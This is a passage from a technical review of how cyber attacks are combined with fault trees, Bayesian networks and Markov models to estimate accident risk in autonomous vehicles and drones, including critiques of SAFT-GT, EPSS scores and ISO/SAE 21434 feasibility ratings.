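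*Integrating cyber attacks within fault trees* (Nai Fovino, Masera and De Cian, 2009) combines attack trees with fault trees to calculate how deliberate attacks and random failures interact in the control systems of critical infrastructure. The goal of an attack tree becomes an event in the fault tree, and its probability passes up through the gates like that of any other event.

In the collision tree, for example, an attacker might have to gain access to the sensor data and then alter the data from both sensors without setting off a check to hide the object. If, for illustration, the probability of gaining access is 0.01 and the probability of altering the data undetected once the attacker has access is 0.1, the probability of A is 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001. For a monitor with its own sensor, the cut set {A, M} becomes {gain access, alter data, monitor fails}, which combines two attack steps with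 one accidental failure. If the monitor shares the raw data, the cut set is {gain access, alter data}, so the attack no longer depends on the monitor failing by accident.

*Quantitative Security and Safety Analysis with Attack-Fault Trees* (Kumar and Stoelinga, 2017) introduces a modelling language that combines fault trees and attack trees. Analysts can use it to estimate the likelihood, cost and impact of a disruption. The table compares attack-fault trees with related kinds of tree.

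| Model | Top event | Basic events | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault tree | System failure | Component failures | Camera, lidar and monitor all fail, and the vehicle crashes |
| Attack tree | Attacker's goal | Attack steps | An attacker reaches the sensor data and hides an object |
| Attack-defence tree | Attacker's goal | Attack steps and defences | An attacker reaches the data, but a check on the data defeats the attack |
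| Attack-fault tree | System failure | Component failures and attack steps | An attacker hides an object, the monitor happens to fail, and the vehicle crashes |

Budde and colleagues compared twelve of these tree languages in 2021 and found none that combined attacks, failures and defences. An analyst can work around this by adding the failure of a defence as a basic event. In the example above, "alter the data without setting off a check" could become "alter the data" and "the check fails to detect the change", joined by an AND gate. This works for a defence that either succeeds or fails, but it leaves out defences that take time or that the attacker can switch off first.

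When an attack is joined to a fault tree, the accidental causes of the same failure also have to stay in the tree. The drone tree in *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems*, discussed earlier, gives lost messages a probability of 0.5, which makes the probability of a crash 0.88. The paper then adds an attack that floods the drone's network with traffic. The attacker has to identify the receiving components (0.1) and generate the traffic (0.8), so the attack has a probability of 0.08. In the published listing of the combined tree, this attack is the only remaining cause of lost messages. Recalculating with the OR formula gives a crash probability of 1 − 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.92 = 0.78, so adding an attack seems to make a crash less likely. If the accidental loss of messages stays in the tree beside the attack, the probability rises to 0.89. The example only illustrates the notation, but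 the same mistake in a real analysis would hide the effect of the attack.

### Why attacks and failures can need different arithmetic

Budde and colleagues show that a plain fault tree and a plain attack tree are mathematically the same object, with the same gates and the same minimal cut sets. They differ once an analyst adds numbers.

For component failures, analysts usually calculate the probability that at least one input of an OR gate occurs. In attack trees, they typically take the largest input probability instead, because they assume an attacker picks the most promising option rather than trying them all. If two attacks have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3, the fault-tree rule gives 0.65 and the attack-tree rule gives 0.5. In an example by Budde and colleagues, a single tree gives 0.455 by the fault-tree rule and 0.35 by the attack-tree rule.

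The gap between the two rules' results widens as the number of options grows. Suppose a vehicle has 23 known software vulnerabilities, each giving an attacker an illustrative 5% chance of success. The fault-tree rule gives 69% if the 23 are independent, and the attack-tree rule gives 5%. The higher figure suits a vehicle that faces many attackers with different skills, or one attacker who keeps trying, while the lower figure suits a single attacker with a single attempt. The analyst therefore has to decide what kind of attacker the tree describes before choosing a rule.

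AND gates raise a similar problem with time. Two components wear out in parallel, so both have failed when the longer-lasting one fails. A lone attacker may have to finish one step before starting the next, in which case the times add up. Budde and colleagues give the example of a burglar who has to deactivate an alarm and silence a dog.

For this reason, attack-fault trees include a sequential AND gate, which starts its inputs one after another. André and colleagues describe the gate as failing as soon as any step fails. They distinguish it from a priority AND gate, which starts all its inputs together but requires them to finish in order. The abbreviation SAND has more than one meaning, so two tools could interpret the same tree differently. André and colleagues use it for the sequential gate, while *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems* first defines it as a "simultaneous" AND,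 whose inputs must all occur at the same moment.

André and colleagues also reverse the usual calculation, leaving the time and cost of each step as unknowns and computing the range of values for which an attack can succeed. A defender can use this range to see how slow or expensive a step would have to become to stop the attack. The method doesn't require probabilities.

### Generating the trees automatically: SAFT-GT

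Drawing an attack-fault tree by hand is slow, and it goes out of date whenever someone updates the software or discovers a new vulnerability. SAFT-GT, the toolchain that *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems* presents, generates much of the tree from the running system. It works in five steps:

1. It asks the running system which software components exist and which of them exchange data. A component that receives data from a compromised one may be compromised too.
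2. It lists the libraries each component uses, with their versions, by checking which files the running programs have open.
3. It looks these up in public databases of known vulnerabilities and builds an attack tree for each vulnerable product.
4. It attaches the attack trees to a fault tree that a safety expert has written by hand. The expert marks the events that an attack could also cause and states what kind of effect the attack must have. An event such as "messages get lost" accepts only vulnerabilities that seriously disrupt a service, so one that merely leaks data does not match.
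5. It converts the result into a dynamic fault tree and passes it to Storm, a program that turns such trees into Markov models and solves them. The output is the mean time to failure, the average time until the top event occurs.

The expert's events, such as "flooding attack", are more general than the database entries, each of which describes a flaw in one version of one library. The team wrote reusable fragments to fill in the steps between them. In one fragment, an attacker can corrupt a platform by corrupting any component on it.

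The test case was a small drone in a laboratory. An external camera system tracked its position, and a control computer sent it instructions over Wi-Fi. The software had 21 components and 43 communication channels, and the toolchain found 265 software dependencies and 77 relevant vulnerabilities. The hand-written fault tree for injury to a person had 33 nodes and 9 gates. After the toolchain attached the attacks, the tree had 1,845 nodes and 814 gates. Part of this growth comes from a text search of vulnerability descriptions, which the paper says is likely to produce false matches.

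The table gives average times over 100 runs, with the tree for injuring a person in the last two rows.

| Step | Average time |
|---|---|
| Find components and data flows | 5 s |
| Find libraries and versions | 274 s |
| Search databases and build attack trees | 553 s |
| Join attack trees to the fault tree | 22 s |
| Convert to a dynamic fault tree and solve | 4 s |

The whole process took about 15 minutes, nearly all of it spent gathering information. Solving the tree was so quick that the model's size was not a problem here. Fifteen minutes is fast enough to reassess a fleet after each software update or daily database update, but too slow to help a vehicle respond to an attack while driving.

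#### How far to trust the result

The toolchain's absolute numbers mean little because the attack probabilities are rough estimates from public scores. The paper sensibly recommends using the mean time to failure only to compare configurations of the same system, but it then reverses the comparison, stating that a falling mean time to failure indicates a more secure and reliable state. A shorter time means that the accident comes sooner, so a drone that followed this rule would choose the more dangerous configuration.

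Another problem in the published excerpt of the converted drone tree is that the rotor's failure probability of 0.7 reappears as a failure rate of 0.7. The toolchain measures attack rates per second, and at 0.7 per second the rotor would last 1.4 seconds on average. An attack that takes weeks would then have no visible effect on the result. The value may only be a placeholder, but even a comparison between configurations needs all the rates in the same unit.

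Seven researchers assessed the approach in a two-hour workshop. Six found it relevant or very relevant overall. One rated it applicable and six were neutral, but they gave this rating before seeing how the toolchain combines the trees. Five were also neutral about how relevant the combined trees are in reality. The researchers judged the toolchain from presentations without using it, and most knew more about safety than about security.

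Their comments are more informative than the ratings. One was sceptical about relying on calculated figures when many successful attacks go unrecorded. Another pointed out that in a system without network connections, the sensors are the only part open to attack. This is a serious limitation for autonomous vehicles, because a database of flaws in software libraries is unlikely to list an attack that exploits the way a sensor works, such as a laser that hides a pedestrian from a lidar. An analyst would have to add most of the spoofing and jamming attacks from the previous section by hand.

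The paper acknowledges other limits. Attack-fault trees cannot represent the system's state, such as whether the drone is hovering or moving fast. The toolchain has no profile of the attacker, and it assumes that a successful exploit becomes steadily more likely over time, but a software patch can reverse that trend. The evidence also comes from only one drone. A survey of joint safety and security models by Nicoletti, Peppelman and colleagues (2021) found that the field still lacked large case studies.

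### What the Ottawa thesis validated

Dai's thesis applies fault trees directly to autonomous vehicles, and its title includes the phrase "Bayesian validation". A Bayesian network is a diagram of events in which each event has a table of probabilities that depend on its causes. Any fault tree can be converted into a Bayesian network by turning each gate into such a table. The network can also represent common causes and events with more than two states, and it can be used to reason backwards from an accident to its likely cause.

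The first of the thesis's two case studies is the collision tree with the five sensors. It has 29 basic events, including "cyberattack". Dai assigned these events random failure rates that total 100 FIT. One FIT is one failure per billion hours, and the thesis takes 100 FIT as the target for level B of the four safety levels in ISO 26262. Over 10,000 hours, this total gives a collision probability of 1 − exp(−0.001), or about 0.001.

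Dai then converted the tree into a Bayesian network, which also gave 0.001. This shows that the conversion preserved the arithmetic. The calculation used no accident or test data, so the result is not evidence that real vehicles collide at this rate or that the tree contains the right causes.

This case study's main finding is that perception contributes most to the risk of collision, with 46.06 of the 100 FIT. Eighteen of the 29 events can each cause a collision alone, and their published rates add up to exactly 100 FIT. Eight of these eighteen are perception events. If all eighteen had the same rate, perception would account for 44.4 FIT, so the finding mostly reflects how many perception events Dai chose to include.

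The 5.28 FIT for cyberattacks, which would mean one collision from this cause in about 190 million hours, also comes from the random assignment. The thesis presents it as a sign of growing risk, but it is slightly below the average for the eighteen events. The tree treats a cyberattack as a single event that always causes a collision, so it cannot show whether an independent monitor would help.

The second case study, on object detection failures, does use data. Dai ran PointPillars, a program that detects objects in lidar measurements, on KITTI, a widely used set of camera and lidar recordings from real roads. Dai took the values that the recordings could not provide from literature and expert judgement. The system is meant for daytime and clear weather, so the figures for rain and fog probably depend heavily on these other sources.

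Dai set the network to "detection has failed" and calculated how the probability of each possible cause changed:

| Event | Before | Given a detection failure | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion (something blocks the view) | 49.50% | 58.72% | 1.19 |
| Weather | 37.78% | 45.76% | 1.21 |
| Limits of the sensor-fusion algorithm | 18.02% | 23.89% | 1.33 |
| Detector misses an object that is present | 12.81% | 17.30% | 1.35 |

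The thesis concludes that weather and occlusion contribute most to detection failures. Its percentages are the probabilities that each condition was present when detection failed, not shares of all failures, so occlusion and weather alone add up to more than 100%. Both conditions are common anyway, which raises their percentages.

The ratios, recalculated here from the published percentages, rank the conditions differently. By Bayes' theorem, each ratio equals the probability of a detection failure when the condition is present divided by the overall probability of a detection failure. A failure is 1.33 times as likely as usual when the fusion algorithm reaches its limits, but only 1.19 times as likely when something blocks the view. Occlusion and weather rank highest in the published results mainly because they occur so often. Dai acknowledges that most of the starting probabilities came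 from expert assumptions or hypothetical failure rates because public data were lacking.

Reasoning backwards from a collision could still be useful for investigating attacks. In the worked collision tree, if the crashed vehicle's monitor has its own sensor, the attack is present in 0.00001 of the 0.00002 collisions per hazard, so the probability that it played a part is 50%. If the monitor shares the raw sensor data, the probability is 0.001 / 0.00101, or 99%. With these illustrative numbers, an investigator should look for an attack first in a vehicle whose monitor shares its sensor data, even though attackers target both kinds of vehicle equally often.

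## What number to give an attack

The 0.001 for the attack in the collision tree was illustrative. An engineer can look up a failure rate for a worn bearing because thousands of similar bearings have failed. Attacks have no comparable record, and a person decides whether and when they happen. Many models still treat an attack as a random fault with a constant rate, such as the 0.1 attacks per hour in a 2022 vehicle model.

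This treatment assumes that attempts arrive at a steady rate, each attempt has the same chance of success, the timing of attempts is independent of road conditions, and attackers compromise each component independently of the others. If the first two assumptions hold, the rate of successful attacks is the rate of attempts times the chance of success. For example, 0.002 attempts per hour with a 5% chance of success gives 0.0001 successes per hour, or one in 10,000 hours. The other two assumptions allow the analyst to multiply this rate by the probabilities of road hazards and other failures.

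Steiner (2016), in *Integrating Security Concerns into Safety Analysis of Embedded Systems*, cites Verendel's survey of security analyses published between 1981 and 2008. These analyses usually assumed that events are independent, that attackers choose the best option, or that security does not change over time. Steiner considers these assumptions generally incorrect. An incorrect assumption can still give a usable number, so it helps to work out how large the error is.

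### Steady attempts with a fixed chance of success

A steady rate is most plausible when many unconnected people each attack rarely. Their combined attempts then look much like random arrivals, even if no individual follows a regular pattern. Steiner mentions that one way to measure such a rate is to set up decoy systems that look vulnerable and count the attacks on them.

The rate will still change over time. Attack tools become cheaper and easier to obtain, and publishing a flaw can lead to a burst of attempts. Suppose the rate of successful attacks is 0.0001 per hour for 900 hours of driving and 0.0041 per hour for the 100 hours after a flaw becomes public, an average of 0.0005. The average and the true rates both give a 39% probability of at least one success over the 1,000 hours, because that probability depends only on the rate added up over time. For the 100 hours after publication,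 however, the average rate gives 5% and the true rate gives 34%. An average is therefore good enough for an annual figure, but not for deciding whether to keep vehicles on the road in a particular week.

A fixed chance of success suits attacks that researchers can repeat under controlled conditions, but not attacks whose outcome depends mostly on the vehicle. In the road-sign tests by Wang and colleagues, the average success rate was 6.67% because the attack always worked on two combinations of car, sign and patch and never worked on the other 28. If every attempt had an independent 6.67% chance, ten attempts would succeed at least once in 50% of cases. But repeating the attack on the same combination doesn't change the result, so ten attempts on one randomly chosen combination still succeed in only 6.67% of cases. An analyst can avoid this error by using two events, "this vehicle is vulnerable"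 and "someone attacks it", and determining whether the vehicle is vulnerable only once for each model or software version.

Data on attacks are scarce. Steiner notes that companies rarely publish successful attacks because they fear losing their customers' trust. The chance that someone will attempt an attack is even harder to estimate, since it depends on the attacker's motives, skills and money, and on access to the system.

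### An attacker who waits for a hazard

An attacker who exploits a software flaw over the internet may be unable to see the road. The hazards in the German motorway recordings lasted about four seconds, which also leaves a remote attacker little time to react, so it is reasonable to assume that remote attacks happen at random times. That assumption is poor for an attacker at the roadside who can see a pedestrian stepping out, or for a driver in front of the CAV who can create the hazard by braking.

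Suppose six serious hazards occur per hour, each lasting four seconds, and an attack is active for 36 seconds per hour, or 1% of the time. If the attack's timing is random, 1% of hazards begin while it is active. An attacker who can see the hazards coming needs only 24 seconds to cover them all, and will hit nearly all of them even with a few misjudgements, which makes the same amount of attack time about a hundred times as effective as it is with random timing.

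The advantage of good timing shrinks when hazards are common. At the motorway study's 160 hazards per hour, hazards take up 640 seconds of the hour, and 36 seconds of attack can cover only nine of them in full. That is 5.6% of hazards, or 5.6 times as many as with random timing. The greatest possible advantage is one divided by the share of time with an active attack or the share of time with a hazard, whichever is larger. Good timing therefore matters most for rare hazards, which may also be the most serious.

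Both kinds of model can represent an attack timed to coincide with a hazard. In a fault tree, the analyst can enter the probability that the attack is active *given a hazard*, instead of the share of time it is active. In the earlier collision tree where the monitor shares the raw sensor data, the attack alone is enough for a collision, so the collision probability per hazard could lie anywhere from 1% to nearly 100%. For a monitor with its own sensor and a 1% failure probability, the range is 0.01% to 1%. In a Markov model, the attack can have a higher rate during a hazard than outside one. The analyst still has to choose that higher rate, and a range shows the uncertainty better than a single value.

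### One flaw in a whole fleet

Independence is a fair assumption for attacks that need a person and equipment beside each vehicle, but not for software attacks. *A simulation framework for automotive cybersecurity risk assessment* (Jayaratne, Kamtam and colleagues, 2024) notes that remote attacks can compromise many vehicles at once, and lists one through a web application that disabled several.

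If each vehicle in a fleet of 10,000 has an illustrative 0.1% chance of compromise per year, independent of the others, about ten are compromised in a typical year, and more than 30 in one year is practically impossible. If instead all the vehicles run the same software, and 0.1% is the yearly chance that someone finds and exploits a flaw in it across the fleet, the average is still ten per year, but nothing happens in 999 years out of 1,000, and in the other year the attacker compromises all 10,000 vehicles.

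A model used only to estimate the average number of accidents per vehicle therefore need not assume that vehicles are independent, as long as each compromised vehicle is equally dangerous. That condition may fail in a mass attack. Jayaratne and colleagues simulated a single car whose engine an attacker had switched off. On a motorway, it caused no collisions and a queue of at most 274 metres. When the car stopped while driving straight across a junction, traffic locked up after 47 to 74 seconds on average, depending on how busy the roads were. Multiplying either result by 10,000 would not describe a city where the whole fleet stops at once and emergency vehicles are stuck in the same traffic.

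The independence assumption also affects the average within a single vehicle, because the AND gates rely on it and the steps of one attack are usually not independent. Steiner observes that an attacker who has succeeded at one step will most probably try the next, so it can make more sense to give the whole cut set one probability. Alternatively, each step's probability can be made conditional on the step before, as in the earlier example of gaining access and altering the data.

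### Rates, probabilities and EPSS scores

A probability needs a time window or an occasion, such as "per year" or "per hazard". For a constant hourly rate λ, the probability over t hours is p = 1 − exp(−λt), so λ = −ln(1 − p)/t. An analyst who knows the window can convert between the two, but finding out which event a published number refers to is harder.

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) is the nearest thing to a public table of attack probabilities. It gives every publicly catalogued vulnerability a daily score, the probability that someone will observe its exploitation within the next 30 days (Mell and Spring, *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities*, 2025). The training data come from a few security companies that monitor their business customers' systems. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (2023) describes how a group of more than 170 experts developed EPSS, with a machine-learning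 model that was 82% better than earlier versions at identifying the vulnerabilities that attackers exploit.

The EPSS documentation, as quoted by the US health agency CMS, refers to "any exploitation attempts", so even a failed attempt on any monitored system counts as an observed event. A score of 0.05 over 30 days (720 hours) converts to about 0.00007 per hour, but this is not the rate at which attackers compromise a particular car. That rate could be far lower, because most attempts have other targets, or higher, because monitoring in company networks may not detect attacks on cars. A vehicle model also needs the chances that an attempt reaches the vehicle and that it succeeds, and EPSS provides neither.

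Misreading the time window of a score can also cause errors. The SAFT-GT toolchain in *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems* uses an older definition of EPSS scores, the probability that a vulnerability is exploited within twelve months of its publication. Reading a 30-day score as a twelve-month one would make the rate about twelve times too low.

Mell and Spring add that the scores are too low for vulnerabilities that attackers have already exploited, because the model excludes past exploitation by design. They propose a supplementary metric that uses old EPSS scores to estimate the probability that exploitation has already occurred. Its margin of error is unknown. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Introduces New Metric to Measure Likelihood of Vulnerability Exploits*, one version divides each 30-day score by 30 to get a daily probability. This is a good approximation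 for small scores. A score of 0.05 becomes 0.00167 per day, which gives 0.049 over thirty independent days. But a score of 0.9 becomes 0.03 per day, which gives only 0.60 over the same period. The correct daily value would be 0.074.

To decide what to patch, Mell and Spring suggest taking the highest of three values: the EPSS score, the new metric, and 1 for any vulnerability on a list of known exploited ones. This is sensible for setting priorities but would be misleading as an input to a fault tree, because it mixes the probability that a vulnerability has already been exploited with the probability that it will be exploited in the next 30 days.

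### Feasibility ratings in ISO/SAE 21434

The car industry's standard method for assessing security risks, from the road-vehicle cybersecurity standard ISO/SAE 21434, uses words instead of probabilities. The standard defines risk as a function of an attack's feasibility and its impact. Jayaratne and colleagues describe feasibility as how easy it is to carry out the attack successfully, rated high, medium, low or very low. Assessors can base the rating on the effort the attack takes, the attacker's route into the vehicle, or the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which scores the severity of vulnerabilities from 0 to 10. The results depend heavily on the assessors' expertise.

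Jayaratne and colleagues also write that the rating determines the probability of a threat, but ease and probability can differ widely. Throwing a stone at a windscreen is easy, but hardly anyone does it. An attack that takes specialists months of work may be almost certain if a government wants it badly enough. The four levels are also ranked without fixed distances between them, so an analyst cannot multiply "low" by a monitor's failure probability of 0.01.

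A CVSS score is not the probability of an attack. Jayaratne and colleagues give a score of 8.3 as the feasibility rating for the 2015 demonstration in which researchers took control of a Jeep over the internet, but this does not mean an 83% chance of attack. CMS quotes the organisation behind CVSS as warning that the score measures severity and should not be used alone to assess risk. An overall CVSS score also includes the impact of an attack, so an assessor who combines it with a separate impact rating counts the impact twice.

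### Working out one attack-defence index

Mollah, Wang and Fang (2025), in *Evaluating Vulnerabilities of Connected Vehicles Under Cyber Attacks by Attack-Defense Tree*, give each attack at the bottom of their tree an index from 0 (most secure) to 1 (most vulnerable). It depends on three quantities:

- n, the number of defences against the attack, up to five
- α, a weight of 1 for no defences, 0.5 for one or two, and 0 for three or more
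- β, a weight for intrusion detection, from 1 for none through 0.67 and 0.33 to 0 for the most advanced

If α is above zero, the index is the larger of α(1 − n/5) and αβ. If α is zero, it is one third of the larger of (1 − n/5) and β.

One of the eight attacks sends false commands to the parts that brake or steer the car. The only defence is command authentication, and there is no intrusion detection, so n = 1, α = 0.5 and β = 1. The two candidates are 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, which makes the index 0.5.

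This 0.5 is not a probability. The formula doesn't include a time period, the frequency of attacks or how well the authentication works, so the index would stay at 0.5 even if nobody ever attacked the car or if the authentication were trivial to bypass. An attack with no defences against it scores 1, which as a probability would mean that the attack is certain to happen.

The index also changes oddly as defences improve. Without intrusion detection, a second defence leaves it at 0.5, a third lowers it to 0.33, and a fourth and fifth don't change it. Mollah and colleagues propose adding plausibility checks on the commands and basic intrusion detection (β = 0.67). The index then falls to 0.34 if only the authentication and the checks count as defences, or to 0.22 if the intrusion detection counts as a third. Such a checklist can help engineers spot attacks with few defences against them, but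 small differences in the index mean little. Mollah and colleagues leave probabilistic modelling to future work.

The table compares the numbers that analysts use for attacks.

| Number | What it measures | What it combines with | What it does not combine with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | Chance of an event in a stated period or per hazard | Other probabilities for the same period or occasion, through fault-tree gates | Rates, without conversion |
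| Rate | Expected occurrences per hour | Other rates in a Markov model | Probabilities in an AND gate, without conversion |
| Attacker's cost | Money, time or effort for an attack step | Costs in the same unit: add the steps of one attack, then compare alternatives | Fault probabilities, by multiplication |
| ISO/SAE 21434 feasibility | Ease of an attack, in four levels | An impact rating, to give a level of risk | Probabilities and rates |
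| EPSS score | Chance of an observed attempt to exploit a software flaw in the next 30 days | Scores of other flaws, to decide what to patch first | A vehicle's fault probabilities, without the chances of reaching the vehicle and succeeding |
| Attack-defence index | Number of defences and level of intrusion detection | The same index for other attacks, to rank them | Probabilities, rates and costs |

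### Steiner's pairs of ratings

Steiner puts random faults and attack steps in the same tree without converting one's rating into the other's. Each random fault gets a probability P, and each attack step gets a likelihood L, such as low (1), medium (2) or high (3). The two ratings pass up through the gates separately, so the top event has a pair of ratings (P, L).

In the dissertation's worked example, the top event is that a controller puts out too high a value. It has four minimal cut sets:

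| Minimal cut set | P | L |
|---|---|---|
| Controller fault | 10⁻⁹ | none |
| Attack through the wired network | none | 1 (low) |
| Attack through the wireless network | none | 1 (low) |
| Attacker alters an input, and error handling is missing | 10⁻⁷ | 1 (low) |

Within a cut set, the fault probabilities are multiplied, and the attack is rated only as likely as its least likely step. The wired attack, for instance, has steps rated medium, high and low, so it is rated low overall. For the top event, the two fault probabilities add up to 1.01 × 10⁻⁷.

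The likelihood of the top event depends on which OR rule is used, as in attack trees. For three attack paths of low likelihood, the rule for a single attacker takes the highest of the three, which is low. To allow for several attackers, Steiner divides each likelihood by the number of levels, applies the fault-tree rule, multiplies the result by the number of levels and rounds up. The same three paths then give 1 − (2/3)³ = 0.70, which converts to 2.1 and rounds up to 3, or high.

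Much of this jump comes from the coarse scale. On a ten-level scale, three attacks at the lowest level would give 1 − 0.9³ = 0.27, which converts to 2.7 and rounds up to 3 out of 10. Steiner acknowledges that the second rule tends to overestimate on small scales and suggests calculating both results to see the range.

The probability in the pair is also easy to misread. For the cut set that combines an attack with missing error handling, 10⁻⁷ is an upper limit, because the calculation assumes the attack is certain. But the total of 1.01 × 10⁻⁷ leaves out the two cut sets that consist only of attacks, so it could be far below the probability that the controller fails.

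Pairs cannot always be ranked. A cut set rated (10⁻⁹, high) has a lower probability but a higher likelihood than one rated (10⁻⁷, low), and the analyst has to decide which rating takes priority. Steiner's most useful advice, which needs no numbers, is to look for cut sets that contain only attacks and add a safeguard so that the attack succeeds only if a random failure also occurs. In the collision tree, a monitor with its own sensor is such a safeguard. Steiner applied the method to an off-road robot, an adaptive cruise control, a farming system and an infusion pump, and in every case found causes of failure that an ordinary fault tree would have missed.

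### Letting the attacker choose

Another approach is to treat the attack as a choice rather than a matter of chance. A Markov decision process is a Markov model in which chance determines what happens next in some states and a decision-maker does in others. *Quantitative analysis of attack-fault trees via Markov decision processes* (Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, 2024) makes the attacker the decision-maker. Component failures have probabilities, attack steps have costs, and the method finds the attacker's best trade-offs between cost and the probability of causing a system failure. These trade-offs form the Pareto front, meaning that any option better than one of them in one respect is worse in the other.

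A tiny tree from the paper shows the idea. A system has two components, and losing either one shuts it down. A component is lost only if it has a random fault, with probability 0.5, and the attacker also attacks it, at a cost of 10. The results depend on when the attacker has to decide:

| Attacker decides | Best options | Highest cost | Probability of shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any faults occur | Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
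| | Attack one component | 10 | 0.5 |
| | Attack both components | 20 | 0.75 |
| After seeing the faults | Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| | Attack one faulty component, if there is one | 10 | 0.75 |

An attacker who sees the faults first has 256 possible strategies, because each of four fault patterns allows four responses. The method finds the best ones without testing them all:

1. It converts the tree into a binary decision diagram, a chart that takes one event at a time and ends in "shut down" or "still running". Faults that the attacker can see come before the decisions that depend on them.
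2. It works backwards from the ends, where the probability of shutdown is 1 or 0 and the remaining cost is zero.
3. At each decision, it keeps both options and adds the cost of the attack to the option that includes it.
4. At each random fault, it averages the probabilities from the two branches and takes the higher of the two costs.
5. At every point, it discards any option that another option beats.

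In the example, if the first component is faulty, the attacker can pay 10 to guarantee a shutdown. If it is not, the second component is faulty half the time, and paying 10 only in those cases gives a shutdown probability of 0.5. The overall probability is the average of 1 and 0.5, which is 0.75, and the highest cost is 10. The attacker pays nothing in the quarter of cases without a fault, so the average cost is 7.5. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg recommends using the highest cost for an attacker with a fixed budget and one target, and the average cost for someone who attacks many similar systems.

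The attacker who waits for a road hazard is in the same position as one who sees the faults before deciding whether to attack. In the example, an attacker who sees the faults first spends an average of 10 per shutdown, while one who has to decide beforehand spends 20 by attacking one component and almost 27 by attacking both. Hiding a vehicle's faults from outsiders could therefore make attacks more expensive, but nobody can hide a pedestrian in the road from an attacker standing nearby.

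In this method, an attack always succeeds once the attacker has paid for it. To model an attack that can fail, the analyst uses an AND gate to combine it with a random event whose outcome the attacker cannot see beforehand. The method therefore still needs success probabilities for such attacks, but it no longer needs a probability that someone will attack.

#### The oil pipeline

The paper's larger example is an oil pipeline that can leak after a combination of cyber-attacks and equipment failures. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg adapted the tree from *Quantitative Security and Safety Analysis with Attack-Fault Trees*, calculated failure probabilities for one year, and used the expected time an attack takes as its cost. Of about two billion possible strategies, four are best when the highest cost matters:

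| Highest cost (expected attack time) | Probability of a leak |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.21% |
| 346 | 0.4% |
| 541 | 5.38% |
| 546 | 100% |

The first row is the risk from equipment failures alone. An attacker gains very little until the time spent reaches 541, and then 1% more time raises the probability from about 5% to 100%. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg concludes that attackers will usually choose the last option unless they have a strict limit. A single attack probability would hide this jump. The jump suggests that a defender should concentrate on the steps that make the last option possible.

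The certainty in the last row comes partly from the simplifications. The method replaces random attack times with their averages, so it gives this attack a time of exactly 546, even though the attack might take half or twice as long. If the unit is days, the attack also lasts longer than the year for which the failure probabilities apply.

The calculation took 80 milliseconds for a tree with 50 nodes, whose decision diagram has 66. Earlier methods translate attack-fault trees into timed automata, which are state models with clocks. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg expects these methods to be much slower because they have to combine a separate automaton for every node, but the paper doesn't compare running times directly because no earlier method calculates the same trade-offs. The problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast for every large tree, and the size of the diagram depends heavily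 on the order of the events. The calculation may therefore not be fast for the 1,845-node drone tree.

An attacker who knows the whole tree and always chooses the best option is stronger than most real ones, so the results are best read as a worst case for a given budget. A manufacturer can use them to see how much an additional defence would raise the cost of an attack, but not to predict the number of accidents, which also depends on how many people have that budget and how often they attack. To estimate accidents per hour, the analyst still needs an attack rate and has to test how much the answer changes if that rate is wrong.

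## Markov models of road hazards and driving failures

To turn an attack rate into an accident rate, an analyst needs a model of how the vehicle handles road hazards when nobody is attacking it. Popov and colleagues built such a model in 2022 from recordings of German motorway traffic, and Kosari and colleagues added an attack component to the same kind of model.

### The states between a hazard and an accident

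The model describes the vehicle and the road together, and it is always in one of these states:

- **No hazard:** every run starts here.
- **Detected on time:** a hazard is present and perception has noticed it at once.
- **Overlooked:** a hazard is present, but the vehicle drives on as if it were not.
- **Detected late:** perception has noticed the hazard after a delay.
- **Accident:** an absorbing state, which ends the run.

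When a hazard occurs, perception either detects it or misses it. A hazard detected on time usually passes, but it leads to an accident if the safety monitor fails to deal with it. A missed hazard can cause an accident immediately, pass by itself or be detected late. Late detection has its own state because braking may no longer be enough by then.

| State | Average stay | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
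| No hazard | 18 s | Overlooked with probability 0.0001 or 0.0005, otherwise detected on time |
| Detected on time | 4.2 s | Accident with probability 0 to 0.000002, otherwise no hazard |
| Overlooked | 0.8 to 3.2 s | Detected late in at least 99% of cases; accident with probability 0.00001 to 0.00005; otherwise no hazard |
| Detected late | 3.6 s | Accident with probability 0.0001 or 0.0002, otherwise no hazard |

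The first two stays come from the motorway recordings. For the third, the team ran a lidar object detector on recordings published by Lyft and measured how long it missed objects. No data were available for the accident probabilities, so the team did a sensitivity analysis, trying a range of values to see which ones mattered.

Readers can recalculate the main results by hand. At 160 hazards per hour, the vehicle meets 1.46 million in 9,100 hours, slightly more than a year of non-stop driving. If perception overlooks one in 10,000, it misses 146. Each missed hazard ends in an accident with a probability of about 0.00001 + 0.99 × 0.0001 = 0.000109, so the expected number of accidents is 0.016 and the probability of at least one is 1.6%, compared with the published figure of "almost 2%".

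Popov and colleagues call this level of safety modest. It amounts to roughly one accident per 50 million kilometres, which is worse than the human rate they quote for deaths (one per hundreds of millions of kilometres) but better than the rate for injuries (one per several million). It is also lower than their benchmark of one severe accident per 100,000 hours, which gives an 8.7% chance of a severe accident over 9,100 hours.

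The monitor must be far more reliable than perception because it has to handle nearly every hazard. If it fails for one in a million hazards detected on time, the same arithmetic gives 1.46 expected accidents and a 77% probability of at least one. The published result is slightly above 80%.

Making perception overlook hazards for longer had no visible effect on safety, because the model fixes the probability of an accident after a missed hazard, whether the vehicle is blind for one second or ten. Popov still lists this result among the non-obvious findings in his 2026 talk, although it follows from the way the model is built. If a vehicle instead crashed whenever it overlooked a hazard for more than three seconds, exponential delays averaging 0.8, 1.6 and 3.2 seconds would lead to crashes in 2%, 15% and 39% of cases.

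The model also has a state for false alarms, which made almost no difference to the results. The team assumed that at most one false alarm in 100,000 causes an accident. This may be reasonable for gentle braking, but the earlier example of emergency braking with a car close behind suggests a much higher rate.

### Stochastic activity networks and the Möbius tool

Popov and colleagues drew the model as a stochastic activity network (SAN), a graphical language for large random models. A SAN has "places" that hold tokens, and here a single token marks the current state. "Timed activities" move the token after a random delay. An activity can have several possible outcomes, called "cases", each with its own probability. For example, the start of a hazard is a timed activity with two cases, "detected on time" and "overlooked".

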